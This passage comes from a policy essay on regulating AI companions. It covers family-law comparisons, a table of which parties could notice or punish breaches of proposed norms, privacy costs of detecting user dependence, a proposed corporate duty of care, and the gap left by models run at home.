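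The comparison is weaker for adults. Family law mostly doesn't regulate friendships, and it gives adults wide freedom to choose their relationships, including bad ones. Few American states treat emotional abuse between adults as a legal wrong, partly because it is hard to define and may involve protected speech. Huntington replies that lawmakers can borrow family law's aims without copying its rules, but they would still have little precedent for helping a lonely adult whose AI companion encourages dependence.

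Her approach does not assume that AI companions are harmful. New York State gives them free to older residents, and people have reported good experiences with them. *The Impact of AI Companions on Family Law* (Huntington, 2026) leaves open whether governments should promote or discourage AI companionship. The answer may differ between a widower with few visitors and a 13-year-old who has stopped seeing friends.

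### What only design or law can reach

The proposed norms differ most in who would notice a breach.

| Norm | Who could see a breach | Who could punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Users don't give bots human names | Usually nobody else | Friends or strangers, if they find out |
| Companies don't give bots human names | Everyone | Customers, if they object |
| AI keeps to the norms of its role | The user and the company | The user, by leaving |
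| AI doesn't claim to have feelings | Anyone who tests it | Customers and the press |
| Companies don't encourage dependence | The company, from its records | Regulators or courts, where the law allows |

Friends can't restrain AI use they don't know about, and a user who is becoming dependent on an AI companion may be the least likely to object. The company can see when someone talks to the companion, for how long and about what. Only the company can change the product for everyone, for example by making the companion stop when told to.

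Using those records to protect people can intrude on their privacy, because a company has to analyse some of its customers' most private conversations to spot dependence. Singer and Sheehan note that China's draft required companies to assess users' emotions while protecting their privacy, which may be hard to do well. It may be safer to restrict everyone's access to features that encourage dependence than to search for the people who have become dependent.

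Companies also have little reason to do this on their own. Fraser and colleagues compare the harm from AI companions to pollution, because the company gains from longer use while much of the harm falls on users, families and public services. They propose a general duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. Companies would want to know exactly what such a duty required, and in Britain similar pressure turned a planned broad duty for online platforms into a set of fairly specific rules.

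Even a strong duty would miss some companions. Suleyman expects that anyone with a laptop and some cloud credits will be able to make AI that seems conscious. Australia tries to reach such developers through a code for online services, which requires sites that distribute AI models to impose and enforce terms of use. But once someone runs a downloaded model at home, no company sees the conversations, and regulators and friends are unlikely to learn of them unless the user tells them.
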